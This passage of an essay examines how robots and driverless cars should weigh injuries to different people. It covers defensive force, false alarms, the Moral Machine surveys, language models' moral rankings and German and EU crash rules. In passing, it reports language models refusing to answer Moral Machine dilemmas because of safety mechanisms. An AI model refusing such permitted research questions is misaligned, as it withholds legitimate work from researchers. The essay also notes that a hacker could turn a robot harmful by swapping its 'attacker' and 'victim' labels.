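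Someone could express this by multiplying the attacker's injury by a discount before comparing it with the victim's. The U.S. Department of Transportation values injuries as fractions of a death, with a critical injury (MAIS 5) at 0.593, a moderate one (MAIS 2) at 0.047 and a minor one (MAIS 1) at 0.003. If the discount is below 0.593, the robot may kill the attacker to prevent a critical injury to the victim's spinal cord. If it is above about 0.06, the robot may not break the attacker's arm, a moderate injury, to prevent a slap, even if the slap counts as a minor injury. Any discount between those two figures gives both results, and choosing one is a moral decision.

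The attacker's injuries should count for less because the attacker is liable to be harmed. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan argued in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005) that someone becomes liable by being morally responsible for a wrongful threat. In *Killing in War* (2009), he distinguished narrow proportionality, which concerns harm to people who are liable, from wide proportionality, which concerns harm to everyone else. A broken arm may be proportionate for the attacker but disproportionate for a passer-by whom the robot hits in the struggle, because the passer-by's injury counts in full.

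Without this distinction, the robot could fail to protect a victim from several attackers. Suppose three men are beating a woman and will certainly cause her a severe injury (MAIS 4, counted as 0.266). The robot can stop them only by causing each of them a serious injury (MAIS 3, counted as 0.105). The men's injuries add up to 0.315, so a robot that minimised total harm would let them carry on. If there were only two men, their total would be 0.210 and the robot would step in, so the attackers would be safer with a third man. Cooney and colleagues' condition that intervention should cause less harm than standing by has the same flaw if it means total harm, although they think that five attackers would make helping the victim even more desirable.

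Discounting the attackers' injuries isn't enough, because with enough attackers the total would still outweigh the victim's injury. At a discount of 0.3, the robot would defend her against eight men but not against nine. It seems better to compare each attacker's injury with hers separately, since each of them chose to take part.

### Attackers who are not to blame

Some attackers are not responsible for what they do. Suppose a care home resident with dementia mistakes another resident for a burglar and starts beating him with a walking stick. A care robot is probably more likely to encounter an attack like this than one by a stranger with a knife.

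Thomson thought that innocence of this kind does not protect an attacker. In *Self-Defense* (1991), she imagined a driver who is trying to run someone down with a truck because villains have injected him with a drug that makes him temporarily insane. She thought the victim may kill him if necessary, because he will otherwise violate the victim's right not to be killed, whether or not he is at fault. If he has therefore lost his own right not to be killed, a third party may presumably stop him too.

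McMahan disagreed. He described a man whose phone someone has rigged so that his next call will set off a bomb and kill an innocent person. The man has no way of knowing this. McMahan thought the man was not liable because he was no more responsible for the threat than the person it would kill. The potential victim might still be entitled to put her own life first. A robot has no life of its own to put first, so on McMahan's view it would have to treat the man and the victim much like two bystanders.

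Under Thomson's account, the robot in the care home may break the confused resident's arm if nothing else would prevent a similar injury to the other man. Under McMahan's, the resident's injuries count in full, so the robot may break his arm only to prevent something clearly worse, such as a fractured skull. Both accounts allow the robot to take the stick away. McMahan's seems the safer basis for a rule in a care home, because many of the attackers there will be ill and the robot can't diagnose them during a fight.

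This difficulty is one reason to keep robots out of violence altogether. *Hands up, Don’t Shoot!* (Asaro, 2016) examined robots that might use force for the police. According to Cooney and colleagues, Asaro advised against developing robots that use violent or deadly force on people, and warned that such robots would struggle with people who are mentally ill, deaf or blind. A deaf man, for example, may keep holding a stick because he didn't hear a shouted order to drop it. Asaro also pointed out that ordinary objects can be used as weapons and that weapons can look like ordinary objects.

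### When the robot has the wrong person

Suppose a robot sees a man kneeling over a woman and can throw him off her. If he is attacking her, she has a 50 per cent chance of a critical injury, which throwing him off would prevent. Being thrown gives him a 40 per cent chance of a moderate injury. With the official fractions, the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.593 = 0.297 for her and 0.4 × 0.047 = 0.019 for him.

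If the robot is mistaken and the man is, say, giving first aid, throwing him carries the same risk of injury and benefits nobody. If p is the chance of such a mistake, throwing him reduces total expected harm as long as (1 − p) × 0.297 is greater than 0.019, which holds until p reaches about 94 per cent. A robot that relied on this calculation alone would throw a man who was 93 per cent likely to be innocent. In 100 such cases, it would injure about 37 innocent people to prevent three or four critical injuries.

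Someone who believes in adding up harms may accept even this, since a severed spinal cord is far worse than ten brief concussions. But the sum would give the same answer if the robot knew that the person was innocent. Suppose the robot could stop the attack by throwing a passer-by at the attacker, with a 40 per cent chance of a moderate injury to her and none to him. The harms would again be 0.297 and 0.019, so by this test the robot should throw her. The sum leaves out the fact that she did nothing to cause the danger, so it can't be the only test.

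Adjusting the weights doesn't help much. Discounting a real attacker's injuries makes the robot slightly more willing to act on weak evidence. Multiplying the weight on an innocent person's injuries by ten lowers the limit from 94 to about 60 per cent, and lowering it to 10 per cent would take a factor of about 130. A designer who wants the robot to be 90 per cent sure before it throws anyone should make that a separate requirement.

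The calculation also assumes that a mistake leaves the victim no worse off. But she may have got on top of her attacker, and the robot would then throw her instead. If this raised her chance of a critical injury from 50 to 100 per cent, the limit would fall to about 47 per cent. In a street fight, the person using force may also be a bystander who has stepped in, as bystanders often do.

False alarms could be common even with a good detector. Suppose a robot recognises 95 per cent of real attacks and mistakes 1 per cent of play-fights and other harmless scuffles for attacks. If harmless scuffles outnumber attacks by 100 to 1, slightly more than half of its alarms will be false. Cooney and colleagues also suggest that people might fake an attack to make the robot do something.

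An innocent man is likely to struggle if a robot grabs him. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) identifies situations in which a person could be justified in using force against a robot that has behaved reasonably. If the robot treated his struggling as further aggression and used more force, it would be punishing him for defending himself. The public might also judge a robot more harshly than a human for using force. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed people videos of humans and robots being abused and found no significant difference in how immoral the abuse seemed. When the victims fought back, however, participants judged the humans less harshly than the robots.

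A robot that is unsure who started the fight can still sound an alarm, call for help or put itself between the two people.

### A rule against ever causing harm

A simpler rule is that a robot should never directly injure anyone. In medical ethics this is the principle of nonmaleficence, or "do no harm". It relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, so it keeps the ban on injuring people in Asimov's First Law but drops most of the ban on allowing harm through inaction. Under this rule, a robot may not injure one person even to save five. Applied strictly, the rule would also forbid the caretaker robot in the 2044 story from holding the attacker if that might hurt him.

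The best argument for the rule is that robots lack the judgement to make exceptions. People don't expect a search-and-rescue dog to decide whose life matters more, and a robot may understand no better than a dog why two people are fighting. The rule also limits what a hacker can do. Vanderelst and Winfield made a helpful robot harmful by changing one line of code, and a hacker might make a robot built to injure attackers injure victims instead just by swapping the labels "attacker" and "victim".

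Another argument bases a robot's duties on those of the people who work with it. A surgeon can't escape her duty to avoid harming patients by handing an operation to a robot, so the robot must keep to that duty as well. This is persuasive in an operating theatre, but in a care home the same reasoning can support the use of force. A night guard may restrain a man who is beating a resident, and doing so may be part of her job, which suggests that a robot that takes over her shift should be able to restrain him too.

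The victim has the most obvious objection to a strict ban on robots injuring people. The ban would leave her to be stabbed to spare her attacker a bruise, which he could avoid by stopping. Nonmaleficence makes more sense as a protection for people who are not liable, such as a passer-by whom a robot might throw. It is much harder to explain to the victim why her attacker should have the same protection.

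Her complaint is even stronger if the care home dismissed the night guard because it had bought a robot. She is then worse off than if nobody had installed the robot, and "merely allowing harm" poorly describes what it does when it stands by. Similarly, a surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient has caused the infection that follows, because removing the sponge was part of its task. Supporters of the ban could answer that the care home should have kept the guard, which is good advice but doesn't help people who live where no guard has ever worked.

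A ban may also block force that would help. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) tested safeguards on vision-language models, which process images and text, as they generated forceful robot movements. In two case studies, the safeguards reduced harmful contact with people's bodies but also reduced helpful contact. A robot with similar safeguards might fail to pull a victim away from her attacker.

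A designer could instead allow only as much force as would be tolerable if the robot used it on the wrong person. Blocking, separating and briefly holding people would usually meet this standard, but a throw with a 40 per cent chance of causing a concussion would not. The robot would still need some evidence of an attack, but a mistake would frighten an innocent person for a few seconds rather than injure them. The pain limits for factory robots are probably too low for this purpose, since a robot that stayed within them would have trouble holding a struggling adult.

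A robot limited to blocking and holding may not stop a gunman in time, so such a rule would do little for his victim. She could fairly say that a robot able to break his arm should do so. Before allowing that, a designer would need a robot that identifies attackers far more reliably than one half of whose alarms are false.

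## The Moral Machine and other surveys of whom a machine should spare

Cooney and colleagues asked about 550 people what they thought of a robot that pushes an attacker. Millions of people used the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016, to choose which of two groups a driverless car should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories.

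In each dilemma, the car's brakes have failed. The car kills one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves, with one to five characters in each group. The visitor clicks on the outcome she prefers and can't answer that the two are equally bad. The 20 characters include a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

A Moral Machine session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test six factors (species, number of characters, age, gender, fitness and social status), with two dilemmas for each. The software also varies whether staying or swerving saves a group, whether its members are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, which makes nine factors in all. The thirteenth dilemma is completely random.

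In the Moral Machine's standard dilemmas, everybody in the group that isn't spared dies. The website has an icon for an injured character, but only in a section where visitors design their own dilemmas, and Awad and colleagues didn't analyse those. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would rather break one person's leg or crush another's hand.

### How clicks become effect sizes

Awad and colleagues summarised the decisions with a statistic called the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For age, it is how often visitors spared young characters minus how often they spared elderly ones, averaged over everything else that varied. Suppose visitors see only two kinds of dilemma. 80 per cent of them save the young group when that means staying on course, and 70 per cent do when it means swerving. The rest save the elderly group.

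| | Spared if the car stays on course | Spared if the car swerves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Elderly | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Average | 55% | 45% | |

The AMCE for age is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, and the same clicks give an AMCE for staying on course of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. In the real data, these effects were 0.49 and 0.06, so visitors saved the younger group in about 74 or 75 of every 100 such dilemmas and chose to stay on course in about 53 of every 100.

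An AMCE measures how often people choose something, not how much they think is at stake. If every visitor thought a child's life worth 1 per cent more than an old man's and always chose to spare the child, the AMCE would be 1, the highest possible value. If three quarters of visitors thought the child's life worth ten times as much and the rest thought the reverse, it would be only 0.5. So a designer can't work out from an AMCE of 0.49 how much weight to give anybody's life.

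The effects also depend on which dilemmas the researchers showed. In the main data, the young always faced older people and men always faced women. Awad and colleagues expected that adding an equal share of dilemmas with similar groups on both sides would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species. Visitors choosing between two groups of children must save children as often as they kill them, so the effect of age would fall from 0.49 to about 0.25 even if visitors' preferences stayed the same.

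### What visitors preferred

Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the elderly. They had weaker preferences for sparing people crossing legally, people of higher status, fit people, women and pedestrians, and for staying on course.

Awad and colleagues also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman ranked highest, and visitors were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an adult. Doctors, athletes and executives ranked above large people, the homeless and the elderly. The criminal ranked second to last, below the dog and above the cat.

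To compare countries, the researchers took the 130 with at least 100 respondents and grouped those whose nine effects were most alike. Three clusters emerged:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** mainly Asian and Islamic countries, such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were weaker here.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preferences for the young, for high status, for women and for fit people were stronger, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker.

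A clustering program will divide almost any data into groups, so the clusters alone are weak evidence of real cultural differences. A comparison with a separate survey of values gives better evidence. People in countries that were culturally closer to the United States on that survey also answered the Moral Machine more as Americans did (a correlation of 0.49). People in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger group, and those in countries with weak legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

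### What the researchers claimed for policy

Awad and colleagues did not propose programming cars to follow these preferences. They wrote that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word, and that public preferences need not be the main arbiter of policy. A footnote in their supplement says they "do not endorse the valuation of any humans above others". They knew that a German ethics commission had ruled out distinctions by personal features such as age. They advised any government that agrees with the commission to prepare an explanation, because they expected a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child.

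Other passages in the paper describe the preferences for humans, for more lives and for the young as possible "building blocks" for machine ethics. They also look forward to machines that, unlike humans, "unerringly follow these moral preferences" once a community has decided what is right. A reader could easily take this as an invitation to program the survey results into machines, despite the warnings elsewhere in the paper.

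### Surveys with a risk of injury

Real collisions seldom kill with certainty. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) replaced certain death with a stated chance of "serious injury", which could include death. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to program their own car. In the scenario, the car meets five pedestrians in a tunnel and can either swerve into the wall, endangering its driver, or carry on into them.

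In the first experiment, 94 people faced five levels of risk from 10 to 90 per cent, always equal for the driver and the pedestrians. They became less willing to choose the wall as the risk rose. Someone minimising injuries would, if anything, become more willing, because choosing the wall prevents 0.4 expected injuries at 10 per cent (0.5 among the pedestrians against 0.1 for the driver) and 3.6 at 90 per cent. The participants seem to have given extra weight to their own safety once the danger became serious.

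The second experiment, with 276 new participants, varied the two risks separately. As expected, people chose the wall more often when the driver's risk was low and when the pedestrians' risk was high. When the driver's risk was low, they tended to choose the wall regardless of the pedestrians' risk.

In the third, 111 people set a threshold for the pedestrians' risk, above which the car should hit the wall. They could also tell the car always to hit the wall or always to hit the pedestrians. The average threshold rose with the driver's risk but stayed below it. With five pedestrians, a driver who wanted as few injuries as possible would set the threshold at a fifth of her own risk, or 10 per cent if her risk was 50 per cent.

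This average can be misleading because de Melo and colleagues counted "always the wall" as a threshold of 0 and "always the pedestrians" as 100. If 70 people out of 100 chose the first and 30 the second, the average would be 30 even though nobody wanted that threshold. The smooth line the researchers drew may partly reflect a mixture of people with simple, opposite rules.

In the last experiment, the driver's risk was always 90 per cent, and 200 people were given made-up figures for how many earlier participants had chosen the wall. Some were told 55 to 85 per cent, depending on the pedestrians' risk, and others only 5 to 35 per cent. Those given the higher figures chose the wall more often. This is a problem for inferring the public's values from a survey, since the answers partly depend on what respondents believe others have said.

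All four experiments varied the probability of harm but left its severity vague, so no participant had to compare a probable broken leg with a possible severed spinal cord. De Melo and colleagues mention one result that comes closer to such a comparison, from a driving simulation by Faulhaber and colleagues. Participants preferred to hit a standing adult rather than a kneeling one, probably because they expected the kneeling adult to be hurt more badly.

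### More crashes, fewer deaths

Cars also distribute risk when no crash is imminent, through how much room they leave other road users. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) showed people in Germany a yellow driverless car between two other road users and let them slide it left or right in 99 steps. The middle position made a collision least likely. Moving the car towards one road user made a collision with that road user more likely and raised the total risk exponentially. Any collision would kill everyone in both vehicles, so "severity" here means the number of people who die.

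Suppose the yellow car is empty, the car on its left holds five people and the car on its right holds one. If the yellow car stays in the middle, its chance of hitting each car is one in a million. If it moves to the right, the chance might fall to 0.45 in a million for the fuller car and rise to 2.24 in a million for the other. Collisions then rise from 2 to about 2.7 per million trips, while deaths fall from 6 to about 4.5. A designer who only wanted to avoid collisions would keep the car in the middle and accept the additional deaths.

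On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it. The shift was modest, roughly two of the 99 steps for each one-point increase in the ratio of passengers. It hardly differed when participants imagined themselves inside the yellow car, even though leaving the middle raised their own risk. They apparently understood this, because when the researchers asked 51 of them which position was safest for themselves, the average answer was almost exactly the middle.

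This is more generous than what surveys about certain death have found. In those surveys, people praise cars that sacrifice their passengers but would rather buy one that protects them. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more altruistic when the sacrifice is only a small risk. That is plausible, though respondents took no real risk by moving a slider.

Participants also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person in it. The cyclist's fragility can't explain this, because a collision killed everyone in either case. Krügel and Uhl note that the extra room could be justified because cyclists pose less danger to others. This would mildly rank people by their conduct. However, in the simplest comparison, with one person on each side, the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

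The review *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports another survey, whose participants preferred a simpler rule. They wanted a driverless car to stay in its lane and brake by default, whether or not this produced the most well-being. People may well want both a predictable car in an emergency and a considerate one the rest of the time.

### Whether people expect robots to sacrifice one for many

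People may not expect the same of drivers and cars. Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues tested whether expectations differ for humans and robots in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), with two online experiments and 316 participants. In their story, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will hit a wall. A repairman, or in another version an advanced repair robot, can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one miner.

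Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to throw the switch, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. They generally thought the man was permitted to throw the switch, but they blamed him more for throwing it than for doing nothing.

A 2016 follow-up by Malle, Scheutz and two colleagues added pictures of the robot. People judged the robot differently from a human when it looked like a machine, but not when it looked like a person. If that holds generally, the public would judge a warehouse robot with a face more leniently for letting the cart roll than a robot arm running the same software.

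The results give designers some reason not to make robots stand still in every conflict dilemma, since people may well blame a robot for doing so. But blame doesn't prove that the robot acted wrongly, and choosing between four deaths and one is easier than choosing between a broken leg and a crushed hand. The shape of a robot's body also doesn't change what happens to the miner on the side track, so the finding about faces is a reason to distrust some of the blame.

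### Prejudice counted as preference

Anyone who used these surveys to rank people would be copying whatever prejudices the respondents had. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a very small neural network on Moral Machine decisions. It learned its preferences from those decisions, without anyone programming them in, and predicted 77 per cent of people's choices. The presence of a pregnant woman raised the network's preference for a group by 12 percentage points, while a criminal lowered it by 10, an old woman by 6 and a homeless person by 4.

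Awad and colleagues found that the preference for sparing high-status people was stronger in countries with more economic inequality, and the preference for sparing women was stronger where women had better prospects of health and survival. A carmaker that followed local opinion would therefore give women less protection in countries where those prospects were already worse.

One reply is to clean the data first. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* analyzes responses from 51,122 Moral Machine users but leaves out gender, fitness and social status, because the ethical theories it compares draw no distinctions on those grounds. This is sensible, but the decision about what to leave out is based on moral theory rather than on the survey. Age shows how hard that decision can be, because respondents may make the same choice to spare a child over an old person for different reasons.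 Some may simply value old people less, while others may think that a child has had less of her life, which is a serious argument.

Removing a preference from trained software is also harder than removing a column from a table. Goel and colleagues hoped that engineers could correct a bias in their network once they had located it. But when they disabled the 45 artificial neurons they had linked to the network's moral scores, its agreement with those scores fell by only about 1 percentage point.

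### A missing third answer

The Moral Machine gave people no way to say that a car should treat everyone alike. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions*, tested the effect of adding that option. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. When they could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9 per cent preferred to do so. If everyone who wanted equal treatment had answered the forced question by tossing a coin, at most about 51 per cent of answers would have saved the women.

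A car can treat people equally by ignoring gender, age and class, or by lacking the sensors to detect them, as Bigman and Gray point out. It could then stay on course or choose at random. This answers defenders of forced choice who might say that the car has to go somewhere and "treat them equally" doesn't steer it. They might also say that people may pick the equal option because it sounds respectable. For gender, the objection to forced choice still seems to me decisive when the numbers are equal, because the forced answer records a tie-break among people whose first choice was to have no ranking.

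### Who answered

Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues describe them as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy public that might buy driverless cars early. Millions of responses make random error very small, but they don't correct for the absence of people who never visited the site. Some countries in the cluster analysis had barely 100 respondents, while the largest national sample had 448,125.

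Nearly half a million visitors to the Moral Machine also filled in a questionnaire on their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. When the researchers split them into two groups by each of these traits, both groups leaned the same way on all nine factors. A more balanced sample would therefore probably change the size of the effects more than their direction.

Paying for a representative sample doesn't fully solve the problem. Krügel and Uhl started with one, but only 1,807 of 4,104 people answered both comprehension questions correctly and stayed in the study. Those who passed may think differently about probability, the subject of the survey, than those who failed.

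### From what people prefer to what is right

Even a perfect survey of the whole world would show only what people prefer. If most people in a town wanted cars to hit the homeless first, the town's cars still shouldn't do it. A designer who wants to turn a preference into a rule for machines also needs a reason why that preference should count.

One candidate is consent. Krügel and Uhl suggest that imposing a risk may be acceptable if there is a consensus for it, and that an algorithm trained on a representative sample could help build one. But an average is a poor substitute for consensus. About a quarter of the Moral Machine's decisions about age went against the majority, and an old man hit by the car has not consented just because other people chose to spare a child, which is the point Thomson makes about the man on the side track.

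A more modest premise is that rules need public support to work. If people find a car's rules repugnant, they may refuse to buy it or to allow it on their roads, and then it can't save lives. So even if the majority is wrong, a government has reason to find out what people think and to explain itself where it disagrees.

Researchers who run these surveys often make only limited claims for them. *How does the method change what we measure?* says that such studies are not a blueprint for self-driving cars but can show where intuitions conflict with moral theories and regulations. According to *Goodness behind a wheel*, some scholars prefer a hybrid method that combines laypeople's intuitions with experts' judgement.

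Philosophers can't dismiss intuitions altogether, since Foot and Thomson also began with what most people say about a tram. They then compared cases, looked for a principle that explained them, and gave up judgements that didn't fit, as Thomson eventually did with the bystander. Responses to the Moral Machine can be a starting point for the same kind of argument. They can support a preference for saving more lives much better than a preference for executives, because there are other arguments for saving more lives.

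### Language models on the same dilemmas

Language models learn from human writing, so researchers have asked whether they share the public's preferences. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused to answer Moral Machine dilemmas in initial tests, and attributes the refusals to built-in safety mechanisms.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations ranging from 270 million to about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most judged 10,000 dilemmas, but those that reasoned at length before answering judged 5,000. Takemoto calculated the nine AMCEs for each model and measured their distance from the human ones by taking the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences.

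Larger models were closer to the human average. The distance was roughly proportional to the model's size to the power of −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21 per cent closer. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for only half of the variation between models, and Takemoto had to use published estimates of the size of commercial models. Models that reasoned at length were also closer, especially the small ones.

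Takemoto calls this an improvement in moral judgement, which assumes that the human average is the target. A model that matched people on eight factors but gave the young and the elderly an equal chance of being spared would have a distance of 0.49, entirely because it did not favour either age group. A model that learned to prefer the young as often as people do would score better. The study measures how well models imitate the Moral Machine's visitors, including in preferences that the Moral Machine's creators declined to endorse.

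### When a ranking goes round in a circle

A ranking can guide a machine only if it is transitive. If a lost hand is worse than a broken hip, and a broken hip is worse than a ruptured spleen, then a lost hand must be worse than a ruptured spleen. If a robot's software instead rates the ruptured spleen as worse than the lost hand, the three judgements form a circle.

With two options, the robot can still choose. With all three, whichever injury it picks, another option looks better. If it compares two at a time and keeps the lesser injury, the result depends on where it starts:

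| First comparison | Lesser injury | Then compared with | Robot causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and hip | Hip | Spleen | Ruptured spleen |
| Hip and spleen | Spleen | Hand | Lost hand |
| Spleen and hand | Hand | Hip | Broken hip |

A robot that kept comparing injuries ranked in a circle would never settle on one. Economists call the financial version a money pump, because someone with circular preferences will pay a little for each swap and end up with what she had at the start. Severity weights can't express the circle either, because the hand's weight would have to be larger than the hip's, the hip's larger than the spleen's, and the spleen's larger than the hand's.

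Surveys can produce such circles even when every respondent is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet showed this for elections in the eighteenth century. Suppose three people rank the injuries from worst to least bad. The first ranks them hand, hip, spleen; the second, hip, spleen, hand; and the third, spleen, hand, hip. Two of the three think the hand is worse than the hip, two think the hip is worse than the spleen, and two think the spleen is worse than the hand. A designer who programmed the majority view on each pair would produce the robot in the table.

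In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for circular preferences in the choices of five language models. The models compared short descriptions of wrongdoing rather than injuries or the Moral Machine's characters. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as care for people's bodies, fairness or loyalty. The researchers prepared six sets of descriptions at different levels of severity and presented all 21 pairs in each set in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models.

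In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more probable answer on every pair. This is far better than chance, since random answers to 21 pairs would form a consistent ranking only about once in 400 attempts. But the model gave the matching answers a probability of at least 90 per cent on every pair in only 8 sets. Letting a model switch between several consistent rankings explained only 13 sets.

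Swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the circles in it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, xAI's Grok rated physical harm the worst of the seven violations before the swap and the second least bad after it. A robot that relied on such a model might choose which of two workers to injure based on which one its camera software listed first.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets, the rankings of four of the five models became consistent, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much like most people's. For three of them, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets. Takemoto's AMCEs are averages over thousands of dilemmas, so a model's results could be close to the human figures even if its answers were inconsistent from one dilemma to the next.

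The test is limited because Wasson and colleagues took the probabilities from the first word of each answer and switched off the models' reasoning, and they left open whether reasoning would help. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, so circular rankings are not inevitable. A designer can also avoid them by giving the robot a fixed table of severity weights, which always ranks injuries consistently, though the ranking may be wrong.

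## German and European rules against ranking people

The German rule against choosing crash victims by age derives from a court case about hijacked aircraft. The Moral Machine's creators expected the rule to cause a backlash.

### The hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed once the authorities had met his demands. Two years later, with the attacks of 11 September 2001 also in mind, the German parliament passed a law that allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft, but only if someone was about to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it. Six frequent air travellers challenged the law.

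The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared this power void, partly because the constitution doesn't let the armed forces use military weapons in disaster relief. The judges also found that by shooting down the aircraft, the state would treat the passengers and crew as "mere objects in its rescue operation to protect others". They held that every human life has equal value and that everyone has dignity, whatever their characteristics, health, achievements or social status.

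The judges considered several defences of the law and rejected them all. They called the idea that passengers consent to being shot down when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". Some argued that the passengers were doomed anyway, but the judges replied that a life has the same protection however little of it remains. They added that nobody on the ground could be sure the passengers were doomed, since a pilots' association had testified that information about events on board would be vague at best. They accepted that the state has a duty to protect the people in the target area, but held that it may use only constitutional means. This last reply depends on the difference between doing and allowing harm, because a state that doesn't shoot fails to save the people on the ground but doesn't kill them.

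Shooting down a plane with only hijackers on board would not violate their dignity, because they would be bearing the consequences of their own choices and could turn back at any time. Philosophers call a similar idea liability to harm. The judgment therefore allows the state to treat people differently because of what they are doing to others, but not because of what kind of people they are or how long they have left to live.

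### The Ethics Commission's compromise

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed 14 people to draw up ethical rules for driverless cars. The chairman, Udo Di Fabio, was a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The other members included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, a Catholic bishop, several professors, and the heads of the national automobile club and the federation of consumer organisations.

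The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. The seventh puts human life above animals and property. The ninth deals with choices between people, and it has four parts:

- **Personal features.** In an unavoidable accident, "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" is strictly prohibited.
- **Offsetting.** It is also prohibited "to offset victims against one another".
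- **Numbers.** "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."
- **Uninvolved people.** Those who help to create the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

A ban on offsetting victims seems to conflict with permission to reduce their number. The Ethics Commission tried to reconcile the two by arguing that nobody knows who will be hurt when the rule is programmed, so a rule that reduces everyone's risk "in equal measure" is in the interest even of the people it later harms. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which injures a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. But it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several.

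The condition of equal measure is very strict. Suppose a rule of sparing the larger group would cut the yearly risk of death from 10 in a million to 6 for people who usually travel in groups, and from 10 to 9 for people who usually walk alone. Everyone gains, but not equally, so the rule fails the condition. Vaccination would fail it too, because some people are much more likely than others to catch the disease or to react badly to the vaccine. A more sensible condition is that everyone should be safer with the rule than without it. The warehouse robot that diverts carts would meet this weaker condition only if the workers rotated between posts.

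The members could not agree on what the car should do when several people are already in danger and it cannot save them all. Choosing the course that kills the fewest people seemed reasonable to them, but they recommended further study. Such cases are probably the most common form of the problem on real roads, where a skidding car may threaten everyone in front of it.

### From recommendations to law

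According to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, the German government adopted an action plan in August 2017 to put the rules into effect. The main result came in 2021, when parliament added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. The section covers driverless cars operating in approved areas.

The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), sets three requirements for such a car's accident-avoidance system. The system must aim to avoid and reduce harm. If it can't avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, it must consider their importance, with human life as the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight those lives further by personal characteristics ("keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher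 Merkmale").

The clause in the bill doesn't list these characteristics. The Library of Congress (2021), in its English summary of the law as enacted, gives age, sex and physical or mental constitution as examples, which match the list in the Ethics Commission's ninth rule. The bill's three duties leave out the other parts of that rule, which cover offsetting victims, reducing their number and sparing uninvolved people. Uninvolved people do appear in a separate duty. When a human supervisor suggests a manoeuvre remotely, the car must check it and refuse it if it would endanger road users or uninvolved people.

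A year later, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in the European Union. When a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable, the driving system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". Unlike the German bill, the regulation also provides that the protection of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to the protection of those inside.

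| | Ethics Commission | German bill | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | No | Yes, once enacted | Yes |
| When the ban applies | Unavoidable accidents | Danger to human lives | Risk to human life |
| Characteristics listed | Age, gender, constitution | None | None |
| Reducing the number of victims | May be justifiable | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Uninvolved people | Must not be sacrificed | Only in the supervisor rule | Not mentioned |
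| Passengers and outsiders | No duty of self-sacrifice | Not mentioned | Outsiders must not come second |

In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation. The amendment changed several definitions and added an annex on self-parking cars, but left the ban and the rule about outsiders unchanged. Since 2022, manufacturers have been limited to registering 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year in the EU. The amendment also prepared for the end of this limit, and self-parking cars are to be the first exception.

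### Injuries that nobody dies of

The binding texts ban weighting people by personal characteristics only when human life is at risk, so, read literally, they don't cover a choice between one person's broken leg and another's crushed hand. The Ethics Commission's rule does cover such a choice, because it applies to any unavoidable accident. None of the three applies to the warehouse robot, because it isn't a road vehicle.

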